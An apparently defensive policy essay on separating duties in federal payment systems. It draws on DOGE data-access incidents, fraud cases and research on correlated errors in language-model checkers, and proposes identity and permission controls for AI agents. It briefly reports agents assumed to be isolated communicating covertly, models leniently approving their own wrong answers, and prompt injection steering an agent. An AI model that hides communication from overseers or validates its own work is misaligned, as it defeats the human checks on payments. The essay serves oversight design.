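On July 21, two senior Democratic senators, Warren and Wyden (2026), wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asking for a timetable for every recommendation in both audits. They also asked whether anyone had received improper access after April 11, 2025, when GAO's review period ended, and whether Treasury would have considered write access for employee B acceptable if the ticket's requester had really wanted it. Neither audit answers that last question, which matters more than the clerical error because a check for mismatches can't catch excessive access that an official has deliberately approved. The senators set a deadline of August 4.

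The senators mistakenly wrote in the letter that the employee had improper access to three systems "for over a year". GAO's dates show that B's access to payment data lasted about a week.

Other agencies had weaknesses similar to Treasury's. GAO's *DOGE* (September 2026) covers several of them, including the Department of Education and the Department of Veterans Affairs. GAO concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that those agencies had protected their systems and data.

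### Copies of Social Security records

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays more than $1.5 trillion in benefits a year. It also keeps the Numident, a database of information people supply when applying for a Social Security number, such as their birthplace, citizenship and parents' names. The most serious claims about DOGE's use of this database come from a whistleblower, and the agency has admitted to different events.

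Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, made the claims through lawyers at the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit, in *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (August 2025). He based much of the disclosure on colleagues' reports and supported it with internal emails and forms.

According to Borges, a DOGE-affiliated employee asked in June 2025 for a private cloud environment and then for full administrative control over it. A career official assessed the plan to copy the Numident there as very high risk and warned that unauthorized access to the data would have a "catastrophic impact". The official advised against using real data and wanted two things in place first: a formal security authorization and the involvement of the agency's infrastructure division, which normally administers such environments. Borges alleges that a senior official aligned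 with DOGE approved the transfer of live data on June 25 without either.

On July 15, the agency's chief information officer, who had come from DOGE, signed a provisional authorization on the grounds that the business need was "higher than the security risk," and accepted all the risks. Borges also reported that this official owned the two cloud accounts involved, and that nobody outside the group could see what code it was running on the data.

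If this account is correct, the agency lost separation of duties while following part of its own policy. The policy required the chief information officer to approve any high-risk request. This is sensible when someone else makes the request, but it offers no protection when the project is the chief information officer's own, unless another official must also approve it.

Borges described a similar problem in March 2025. Four user profiles allegedly gave DOGE members access to databases without the usual written request and supervisor's approval. The profiles included write access and allowed logins that identified a device rather than a person, which could have made it impossible to tell who had done what.

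The disclosure does not allege that an outsider obtained the cloud copy. The agency said at the time that the data was in a long-established environment walled off from the internet and that it knew of no compromise.

The agency made its admissions in January 2026, in a lawsuit that unions and a retirees' group had brought over DOGE's access. The government filed a notice correcting its earlier statements to the court, and Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, forwarded it to the appeals court. No judge or auditor has tested the agency's account, but it is more credible because it goes against the agency's interests.

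The agency admitted that DOGE team members had shared data through the servers of Cloudflare, an outside company, from March 7 to March 17, 2025. It had not approved Cloudflare for storing its data and did not know about the sharing until it conducted a review. It still cannot determine what data the team members shared or whether the data remains on the servers. An official had earlier told the court under oath that the agency continuously monitored its network and controlled and tracked access to all its records. The agency maintains that this statement was accurate. If so, monitoring its own network was not enough to show where the data went.

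Another admission concerns an encrypted file that a team member emailed to the Department of Homeland Security on March 3, 2025, copying in a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Labor Department. The agency believes that the file contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. Unlike at Treasury, where weak encryption exposed the data, the encryption here has kept the agency's own investigators from opening the file to check. An agency that requires encryption should also keep a way to decrypt what its users send.

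The notice also corrected the record on compliance with a court order. On March 20, 2025, the judge had temporarily barred the team from personal data, and four days later the agency certified that it had revoked all access. In fact, one team member had been searching the Numident until about 9:30 that morning, and the agency ended the team's access around noon. It then gave one member access to ten more sets of personal data on March 26 and withdrew it, unused, a week later. Another member had a call center profile with access to personal data from April 9 to June 11, and the agency did not know whether that person had viewed any. Removing an account's permissions is therefore not enough, because somebody can grant them again.

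The notice contains nothing about the cloud copy, so that part of Borges's disclosure remains an allegation. The same is true of a later claim that a former DOGE software engineer told coworkers about putting Numident and death records on a thumb drive and planning to share them with a new employer. Bracken (2026), in *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*, traces this claim to a whistleblower complaint that the agency's inspector general highlighted.

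More evidence may emerge in court. In April 2026 an appeals court vacated the order restricting DOGE's access but left room for the plaintiffs to seek evidence, Law&Crime reported. The trial judge, Hollander (2026), then allowed them to seek it. The Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) argued that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. Hollander's *Order* (2026) of June 26 denied that motion. In November the watchdog group American Oversight filed a separate suit for the agency's communications with DOGE after receiving no documents in response to its requests.

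### The contractor who copied tax returns

Charles Littlejohn worked on IRS systems as an employee of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. He pleaded guilty in October 2023 to disclosing tax return information without authorization, so the main facts of his case are not in dispute. A federal judge sentenced him to five years in prison in January 2024.

According to the Justice Department, Littlejohn searched an IRS database using broad terms that concealed whose returns he wanted. He first took Donald Trump's returns and later those of thousands of the wealthiest Americans. The IRS had controls to detect and stop large transfers from its systems, but he evaded them by uploading the data to a private website. He stored returns on personal devices, including an iPod, and gave the data to *The New York Times* in 2019 and to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, in 2020. Treasury later estimated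 that the breach affected about 406,000 taxpayers, and in January 2026 it canceled its contracts with Booz Allen.

Littlejohn had a valid account and didn't need write access or anyone else's password. The first weakness was that a single contractor could search the returns of people unrelated to any assigned work. This violated least privilege, the rule that users should have only the access their tasks require. The second was that the transfer controls did not cover every way to move data out. Treasury's laptop controls later had the same gap on a smaller scale, since they blocked employee B's USB device but not B's email.

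### Which failures would recur with an AI agent

GAO warned that the weaknesses at the Fiscal Service could lead to serious incidents involving other users with broad access, such as system administrators. It did not discuss AI agents, but several of the failures had little to do with the user being human.

The mistaken grant of write access would probably recur with AI agents, and it could do more harm. An administrator can misread a ticket for an agent's account as easily as one for an employee's. Employee B had to wait for credentials and a guided tour, which gave staff time to notice the error. An agent might receive its credentials automatically and start work within seconds. If its task included correcting records, it could use the excess permission without intending to misuse it. The agency would need to check an agent's permissions before activating the account, because a check the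 next day could come too late.

Improper sharing would also recur with agents. An agent that can read payment data and send email could do what employee B did, perhaps because a user asked it to or because the recipient appeared to be a colleague. The Treasury leak also shows that limiting an agent's own database access is not enough, since a person or another agent might give it the file. Broad searches helped Littlejohn hide his theft. An agent may run thousands of them as part of its normal work, so an improper one would be harder to spot.

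Ordinary office use of AI can leave a gap much like Employee A's unrecorded viewing. If an employee opens a payment record and pastes it into an agent's chat window, or if the agent works through the employee's account, the payment system will record only the employee. Device-based logins of the kind Borges described would create a similar gap if several agents shared one account. In each case, investigators might know which record somebody opened but not whether a person or a program had used it.

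Agents are also likely to leave copies of data outside the agency's control, because they often keep working files, conversation histories or stored notes, sometimes on a supplier's servers. An agency that has not arranged in advance to inspect and delete those files could be unable to determine what is there, as the SSA is with Cloudflare. The official who sponsors an agent will often be the most eager to accept its risks, so someone else should have to approve them.

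Controls that rely on a person's understanding and sense of obligation, such as security training, are harder to apply to AI agents. Training is meant to teach employees the rules and make them more careful. An agency can put the same rules in an agent's instructions, but the agent may still fail to follow them, and completing a course would not show that it will. The nearest substitute is to test the agent on realistic cases, including requests to share data improperly, before it gets access, and to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

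Signed rules have no direct equivalent for AI agents. GAO wanted a signature so that the bureau could hold employee B accountable, and an agency can't do that with a program. The employee who answers for the agent could sign instead, provided that this employee can see and limit what the agent does.

Agencies use exit interviews to remind departing employees that they must keep protecting what they have seen. An agent needs no reminder, but an agency that retires one has to cancel its credentials, delete its stored data and get the supplier to confirm that no copies remain. The agency also needs an event that triggers this work. When Employee B resigned, the bureau knew to close the account, but an agent that nobody uses anymore may keep its access until someone remembers that it exists.

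## Dividing a payment between people and agents

Accountants usually divide a payment into four duties and give each to a different person: authorizing the payment, recording it, holding the money, and reconciling the books with an outside record such as a bank statement. Someone who performs all four duties can take the money and falsify the records to hide the theft.

### One comptroller with every duty

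Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, stole $53.7 million over two decades from a city of fewer than 16,000 residents. *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois, describes her method. In December 1990, Crundwell opened a bank account in the city's name, labeled it as a sewer fund that did not exist, and kept sole control of it. She then moved city money into it through a genuine city account, the Capital Development Fund.

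On September 8, 2009, for example, she wrote city checks for $150,000 and $200,000 and deposited both in the Capital Development Fund. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 check payable to "Treasurer" and deposited it in the secret account. A false invoice recorded this as a payment to the state for sewer work. She spent $225,000 of the money on a horse called Pizzazzy Lady. Over the years she made 159 such invoices to show the city's auditors.

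The Las Vegas Sun reported that Crundwell had sole control of the city's finances for years. She also collected the city's mail, so nobody else saw the secret account's bank statements. When she was away, she asked a relative or a colleague to set her mail aside. The scheme came to light in 2011, when she took 12 weeks of unpaid leave and the employee covering for her asked for all the city's bank statements. One was for an account the mayor had never heard of. The mayor reported her to law enforcement that fall, and she was arrested in April 2012.

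The city's accounting firm said it had warned Dixon for more than 10 years that it did not separate duties enough, according to local newspaper coverage cited by CPA Practice Advisor (2013). The firm had reason to stress those warnings because the city blamed it for missing the theft. Its auditors had been comparing Crundwell's records with invoices she had also written. Her replacement found the theft by looking at a record from the bank.

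Crundwell's case shows that an agency loses an independent check if it lets one agent prepare payments, post them to the ledger and reconcile the ledger with the bank. It doesn't show how often an AI agent would go wrong, because Crundwell was a dishonest person. Since an agent takes no leave, the agency would have to arrange for someone to stand in for it, for instance by having an employee redo its reconciliation from the bank's own records for a few weeks each year.

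### Static and dynamic rules

Computer scientists have studied how to build this division into software since the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) called the principle separation of privilege and argued that "a protection mechanism that requires two keys to unlock it is more robust" than one that needs a single key (reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005). From the start, the principle allowed different programs, organizations or individuals to hold the keys, so that one accident, deception or breach of trust isn't enough to open the lock.

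David Clark and David Wilson applied similar ideas to business computing in 1987. Their model has two main safeguards against fraud and error. The first is the well-formed transaction, which means staff can change financial data only through approved programs that keep the books consistent. The second is separation of duty, which divides the work among several people. Nash and Poland explain why the first isn't enough in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990). A computer can check that a ledger balances, but it usually can't check that the ledger matches what happened, for example that the desks on an invoice reached the warehouse. Separation of duty provides indirect evidence of this, because each person vouches for a part of the work.

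Clark and Wilson's system enforces the division with a list of permitted combinations, each naming a user, a program, and the data the program may handle for that user. The system refuses anything that isn't on the list. Another of their rules prevents whoever certifies a program from running it, which is a useful precedent for restricting the people who approve an AI agent's instructions.

Nash and Poland use invoices to compare two ways of separating duties. Under a static rule, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them, supervisors authorize payment, and nobody holds two of these roles. If $R(u)$ is the set of roles that user $u$ holds, the static rule for two conflicting roles $r_1$ and $r_2$ is:

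$$\{r_1, r_2\} \not\subseteq R(u) \quad \text{for every user } u$$

Treasury applies a static rule to payment schedules, since nobody may be both a data entry operator and a certifying officer. Many offices are more flexible. A purchasing officer with nothing to do may help enter a backlog of invoices, but must not then verify an invoice that he or she entered. This is a dynamic rule. It looks at what a user has already done to a particular item:

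$$\text{allowed}(u,t,d) \iff (u,t,d)\in A \ \text{ and } \ (u,t',d)\notin H \ \text{ for every } t'\neq t$$

Here $t$ is a type of transaction, such as entering or verifying, and $d$ is the item, such as an invoice. $A$ is the set of authorized combinations, and $H$ is the history of what users have done. If an officer named Lee enters invoice 17, the history then contains (Lee, enter, 17), so the system will not let Lee verify that invoice. Lee may still verify invoice 18.

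Nash and Poland also propose a simple way to enforce the rule. Each invoice carries a label with one slot for each type of transaction. When someone completes a step, the system writes that user's name in the matching slot, and it refuses any user whose name already appears in a different slot. If somebody changes the invoice afterward, the system clears the affected slots and those steps must happen again. Clearing the slots matters when agents correct records, because an approval should lapse if an agent changes the bank account number after the officer has approved the payment.

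The method makes an exception for lunch breaks. If the only supervisor on duty has already verified an invoice and therefore can't authorize it, a colleague may repeat the verification and replace the supervisor as verifier, which frees the supervisor to authorize. This is reasonable with people because the colleague accepts responsibility. But an AI agent would always be available to repeat a step, so an office could use one to clear every conflict, and the rule would no longer provide any protection.

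The dynamic rule also depends on what counts as a user. An employee who controls two agents with separate accounts could have one draft a payment and the other verify it, and the system would see two different names. An agency can close this gap by recording which employee answers for each account. If $o(u)$ is that employee, or the user in the case of a person's own account, the rule needs another condition:

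$$o(u') \neq o(u) \quad \text{whenever } (u',t',d)\in H \text{ and } t'\neq t$$

Some conflicts require a static rule. A supplier's bank details and its next invoice are separate items, so a dynamic rule applied only to the invoice will not detect that the person preparing the payment changed the bank details last month. Agencies should therefore bar anyone who can change supplier bank details from preparing payments.

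### What control AC-5 requires

NIST's separation of duties control, AC-5, requires an agency to identify and document the duties of individuals that need to be separated, and to define access permissions that support the separation. NIST leaves each agency to decide which duties to list. An agency that lists only the duties of its human staff could satisfy the wording while leaving its AI agents' duties undivided.

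In its discussion of the control, NIST recommends dividing work among "different individuals or roles" and says that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. It also tells agencies to consider all their systems together, because permissions that are harmless in separate systems can be dangerous when one person holds them all. This advice fits agents well, since they often connect systems that used to be separate.

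The word "roles" leaves the same loophole as "units" in Circular A-123, because an agency could assign a separate agent to each role. But NIST says the control is meant to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". That means a wrongdoer should need an accomplice, but an employee who runs both agents could act alone.

### A matrix of incompatible duties

Agencies can fill in AC-5's blank with a matrix showing which duties to keep apart. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, in *Segregation of duties*, lists pairs for ordinary offices, such as maintaining supplier records and processing invoices, or ordering goods and confirming their delivery. For technical work, the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* gives development, testing, administration, security and account setup as examples of jobs for different people. A payment process that uses agents needs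 both kinds of separation.

| Duty | Keep apart from | What one holder of both could do |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining payees' bank details | Preparing or certifying payments | Redirect a genuine supplier's money |
| Ordering goods | Confirming delivery | Have the agency pay for goods that never arrived |
| Preparing a payment | Certifying it | Pay a false invoice without a second check |
| Preparing or certifying payments | Reconciling the accounts | Hide a wrongful payment afterward |
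| Writing the agent's instructions | Certifying the payments it drafts | Tell the agent to draft a false payment, then approve it |
| Changing the agent's model | Approving the new model for use | Introduce a model that misses errors the old one caught |
| Granting the agent's permissions | Directing the agent's daily work | Give the agent extra access and then use it |
| Reading the agent's logs to check its work | Directing the agent, or changing its instructions, model or permissions | Overlook or conceal one's own misuse |

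One employee can cover more than one of the eight rows. For instance, whoever reconciles the accounts could also read the agent's logs, because both jobs check work done by others.

The lower half of the matrix covers control over the agent, which can be as useful to a thief as control over payments. The Serious Fraud Office advises organizations to analyze users' permissions to find anyone who can complete several functions that should be separate. With agents, that analysis has to include what each employee can do through an agent. A data entry operator who can't edit bank details, but can instruct an agent that edits them, effectively holds both duties.

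Changing the model is the hardest of these duties to assign, because the supplier often does it. If the contract lets the agency delay or refuse an update, the agency can still require that an employee who did not request the change decide whether to accept the new version.

An agent should not oversee its own work. *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls*, a column by Palacio, an IT analyst for a California county, draws on the controls in financial software. It proposes that no AI system should set its own objectives, approve its own actions or validate its own outputs. *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, has similar limits and lets an agent grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. In the design's pattern for running code, no party both writes and runs a program, and each approval specifies the program's exact bytes so that nobody can substitute another version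 afterward. Agencies could apply the same idea to an agent's instructions by making each approval cover one exact text and one model version. They would also need to stop an agent from creating a second agent with more access than its own.

### Whether two agents count as two parties

Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "principal" for any entity to which a computer system grants permissions, and they describe it as "the unit of accountability". Two agents with separate accounts are two principals in this technical sense. Separating the accounts has some value, because an outsider who steals one agent's credentials can't complete a payment that needs both agents.

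Dividing a payment between two agents offers no protection against a dishonest employee who directs both, so two agents under one employee still count as a single party. Assigning the agents to different employees is better, but only if neither employee can instruct the other's agent.

Separate accounts do not guarantee that agents work independently. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents assumed to be isolated from one another had been communicating. An agency that relies on one agent to check another should therefore block all channels between them except the record under review.

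A supplier's agent is a different party from the agency's, but it can't check the agency's payments because the supplier wants to be paid, and the agency doesn't control it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make the broader point that an organization loses direct control once its agents deal with other organizations' agents.

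Two agents with separate accounts, separate owners and no means of communicating may still make the same honest mistake, such as accepting a wrong invoice, if their models have the same weakness. A second agent helps catch these mistakes only to the extent that its errors differ from the first agent's.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured this overlap on tests with known answers. None of the tests involved government payments, so the results suggest what kind of problem to expect in a payment office but not how large it would be.

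Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so choosing more accurate models does not automatically make a better pair.

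The pattern also appears on legal questions, which are somewhat closer to the work of a payment office. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but was often outvoted.

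Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, using 1,000 items that 100 people had already labeled. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the effective number of votes is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

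The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Part of this may come from the task, since people often disagree about such sentences, but the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate test with definite answers. Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, assuming for simplicity that the annotators were interchangeable.

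Studying models in pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Still, an agency that plans to use several checkers should measure how often all of them fail together.

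The weakest arrangement is to have a model check its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and hid which model had written each answer. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Giving the same model a fresh conversation and the title of "reviewer" therefore doesn't make it independent.

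Payment checkers might share fewer errors than the exam results suggest. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had leading models check agents' work against written requirements. Three of the best, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had only 16.1 percent of their errors in common on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. Some were too strict and others too lenient. Checking an invoice against a contract is more like this work than like a multiple-choice test, where every model can choose the same plausible wrong option. But an agency can't assume its checkers will share fewer errors until it has tested them on its own past errors.

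### What shared errors would do to a million payments

This example uses invented figures to show how much the overlap matters. Suppose an agent drafts a million payments and gets 1,000 wrong. A second agent checks every payment and misses 5 percent of the errors. If its misses are unrelated to the first agent's mistakes, it catches 950 errors and 50 get through.

Now suppose that the checker shares 60 percent of the first agent's errors, meaning that it has the same blind spot and always misses them. That lets 600 wrong payments through. The checker still misses 5 percent of the other 400, which adds 20, so the total is 620. If $s$ is the share of errors that the two agents have in common, the number that get through is:

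$$1000 \times \big(s + 0.05\,(1-s)\big)$$

This example assumes that the checker would also make 60 percent of the first agent's errors. That figure differs from Kim and colleagues' 60 percent, which counts only cases where both models were wrong. If the checker made only 20 percent of the first agent's errors, 240 wrong payments would still get through, nearly five times as many as with independent errors.

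An agency could easily mistake the second situation for the first. If it tested the checker on randomly chosen errors, it would measure the 5 percent miss rate and expect 50 wrong payments. Improving the checker's general accuracy would not help much. Cutting its miss rate on unshared errors from 5 percent to 1 percent would reduce wrong payments from 620 to 604, while cutting shared errors from 60 percent to 50 percent of all errors would reduce them to 525.

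### Choosing the second checker

Reid and colleagues recommend using a different model for the checker when one model verifies another's work. This at least avoids the extra leniency that models show toward their own mistakes, but the further benefit seems modest. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 openly available models from five families, including their internal signals of whether a claim was true. On one measure based on these signals, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. On another measure, that share rose slightly.

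Their formula explains why. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two checkers each accept 10 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from about 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Halving each checker's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to about 2 percent. A weak model from a different supplier may therefore be a worse choice than a stronger one from the same supplier.

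Agencies could choose models by their behavior instead of their brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by measuring how well a file-compression program could compress their answers together, which reveals similarities in how they write. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong majority votes than equally capable groups. This is a useful gain from a test that takes little computation, though most of the errors remain.

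Fixed-rule checks avoid shared model errors because they don't use a language model. A conventional program can refuse a payment unless the supplier, the order, the delivery record and the bank account all match. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI code reviewer with no outside statement of what the code should do ends up checking the code against itself. A payment checker that has only the invoice has the same limitation. For routine payments, a fixed comparison with an independent record should therefore be a better check than a second agent reading the same document.

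Such rules can't determine whether an unusual but properly documented purchase makes sense, and a badly written rule repeats the same mistake on every payment it checks. Their reliability also depends on who maintains the reference records. If the drafting agent can edit the supplier's bank details, the rule will compare the agent's draft with the agent's own entry, and the two will match even if the details are wrong.

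Where a rule can't settle the question, an agency can at least test its checkers for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller or larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30 to 78 percent of shared errors in their text answers. It can't detect when two agents consistently give the same wrong answer, such as that a fraudulent bank account belongs to the supplier.

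An employee in one of the roles can call the warehouse and be held accountable for the decision, which neither a rule nor a second model can do. Treasury should therefore keep its rule that a person certifies payments, even if agents do most of the preparation. The certifying officer should see the original records as well as any summary.

Finance offices have previously had clerks prepare payments without being accountable for them, and made the officers who approved the payments accountable instead. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device that offices used in 1990 to authenticate payment instructions. Clerks typed in the details without logging on. Officers from two separate teams then confirmed the details on its small screen and were answerable for the clerks' accuracy. An agent could take the clerk's place. But the device held only about 50 instructions, while an average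 PAM schedule holds roughly 3,000 payments, too many for a certifying officer to read one by one.

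## Agent identities and permissions

A payment system can separate duties only if it can identify who takes each step. Suppose an AI agent enters an invoice through one clerk's login and later verifies it through another clerk's. The system would record two people and accept the invoice, even though the same agent did both steps.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes sharing an employee's login as a common way to give an agent access. The agent can then do everything the employee can, including things its task doesn't require. If the agent misbehaves, the agency can't revoke its access without locking out the employee too. The employee can also deny making any change recorded under their name. This is especially problematic for certifying officers, who are legally responsible for what they certify.

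An employee can cause the same problem without giving anyone a password. Many people install agents on their own computers, where the agents run with the user's permissions and other systems treat their actions as the user's. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where they can reach only a few files and programs.

Agencies sometimes give software a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. This works if one program uses it. If several programs share the account, it needs every permission that any of them needs, and its records don't show which program acted. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a team in a hurry puts a purchasing agent on an existing account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers'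 bank details, which the finance system approved automatically.

Each agent should have its own account, credential and permissions, and a named employee who is responsible for it. An agency that uses the same software for two jobs, such as summarizing contracts and drafting payments, should set up a separate identity for each job. Otherwise one account would have the permissions for both.

*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to a digital signature of its current code and model. Systems would check this identity at every critical operation. If someone replaced the model without approval, the signature would no longer match and the payment system could refuse the agent. This would help enforce the rule that an approval covers one model version. But when a supplier runs the model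 on its own servers, the agency can't inspect the model and would have to trust the supplier about which version is running.

### Delegated access step by step

An agent with its own identity still needs a way to act for an employee. The usual tool is OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access without a password. An OAuth authorization server issues tokens, which are signed digital passes that other systems accept. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another.

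Suppose Ortiz, an invoice clerk, wants an agent to draft a payment.

1. Ortiz signs in with an agency identity card, and the authorization server issues a token that names Ortiz.
2. Ortiz asks the agent to draft a payment for invoice 17, and the invoice software passes the agent Ortiz's token.
3. The agent proves its own identity with a cryptographic key and gets a token that names the agent.
4. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for access to the payment drafting system.
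5. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that this agent may act for Ortiz. It then issues a new token that names them both.
6. The agent presents the new token to the drafting system, which checks the rights of Ortiz and the agent before it creates the draft.

The new token contains several fields that matter for control:

| Field | Value in this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Ortiz | The employee for whom the agent is acting |
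| act | Invoice agent 4 | The program making the request |
| aud | Payment drafting system | The system that should accept the token |
| scope | Create drafts | The kind of action the token allows |
| exp | Ten minutes after issue | The time at which the token stops working |

In the last step, the drafting system should allow only what the employee, the agent and the token all permit. If $P$ stands for a set of permissions, the rule is:

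$$P_{\text{allowed}} = P_{\text{employee}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{token}}$$

If a data entry operator asks an agent to edit bank details, the request fails because the operator lacks that permission, even if the agent has it. The OAuth standard provides the names of both the employee and the agent but leaves the agency's software to compare their permissions, so an agency could adopt token exchange and still check only the employee's permissions.

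The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the employee. Nobody can tell such a token from one the employee obtained directly, according to *Token Exchange Impersonation* on the demonstration site Token Protocol Explorer. Agencies should turn this option off for agents because it recreates the shared login.

Delegation is harder to control when one agent calls another. The token can list the whole chain of agents, but under the standard a system bases its decision only on the employee and the current agent. An agent with read access could therefore pass work to a second agent that can draft payments. To prevent this, the authorization server has to make sure that no token exchange widens the permissions.

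Several engineers have proposed standards for delegating authority to AI agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would add one field for the agent and another for the person or system that started the work. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) would narrow an agent's authority through token exchange and tie each token to one resource and one sender. These are drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. An earlier draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), would have had users consent to a specific named agent, but it has already expired. An agency that builds on a draft may have to rebuild later, whereas basic token exchange is an approved standard.

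Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen token, but whoever holds an ordinary token can still use it until it expires, and a program can do a lot in ten minutes. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes the agent sign each request with a private key, so a thief would need the key as well. It doesn't protect against an attacker who manipulates the agent itself, for instance through prompt injection, because the agent would sign the harmful request with its own key.

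Some agents work overnight with no employee signed in. They have to act on their own authority, so only their own permissions limit what they can do. An overnight agent should have a separate identity from any agent that takes requests from staff. Otherwise, an employee might be able to use the overnight agent's permissions through an ordinary request.

### What NIST has proposed

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, asked for comments on a possible project about agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing how far existing standards, including OAuth, could cover agents. The project would look at how to tell agents apart from people, manage their permissions, link them to specific users,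 record their actions, and track where their instructions and data came from. The NCCoE intends to produce a practice guide with a worked example.

In the paper, Booth and colleagues raise more questions than they answer. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also ask how a system would detect an agent combining records that an employee may see separately into a result the employee should not see.

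The proposed scope would leave out some government payments. It covers agents inside an organization and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it would not cover a university's agent that draws down a federal grant. The three suggested use cases are office work, security and software development. None is about payments, although an agency could adapt much of the office example.

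The paper drew more than 600 formal comments, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The center has since published a summary of them and opened an online resource hub, but in November NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the draft project description as a future step. In October, a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed the August post on bad practices.

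Agencies have one finished document to work from, NIST's (2026) guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, issued in September. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. They apply to tokens in general, so agencies can use them for AI agents now.

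Respondents to a separate NIST inquiry into agent security gave similar advice. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that many respondents wanted unique credentials for agents, narrow permissions and very fast revocation. They also agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some respondents, such as Okta, sell identity products and would profit from such rules, but the reasons for separate identities don't depend on their advice.

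Agent identities that work across agencies will take longer to establish. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing agents' identities across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A State Department agent could have a valid identity there that a Treasury system doesn't recognize.

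### Least privilege at each level of access

An identity identifies who is making a request, and permissions determine what the system will allow. NIST's control AC-6 requires agencies to give users, and programs acting for users, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. Like the control on separation of duties, it is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. An enhancement to AC-6 prevents software from running with more privileges than the person using it. It is in none of the baselines, so an agency that wants it for agents has to add it.

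The safest way to let an agent read records is to give it a read-only copy, so that it can't alter the originals. But the copy is a second store of private data that someone has to protect, which was the worry about the Social Security records in the cloud. It also goes out of date, so an agent checking an invoice against yesterday's copy would miss a change made this morning to the supplier's bank details.

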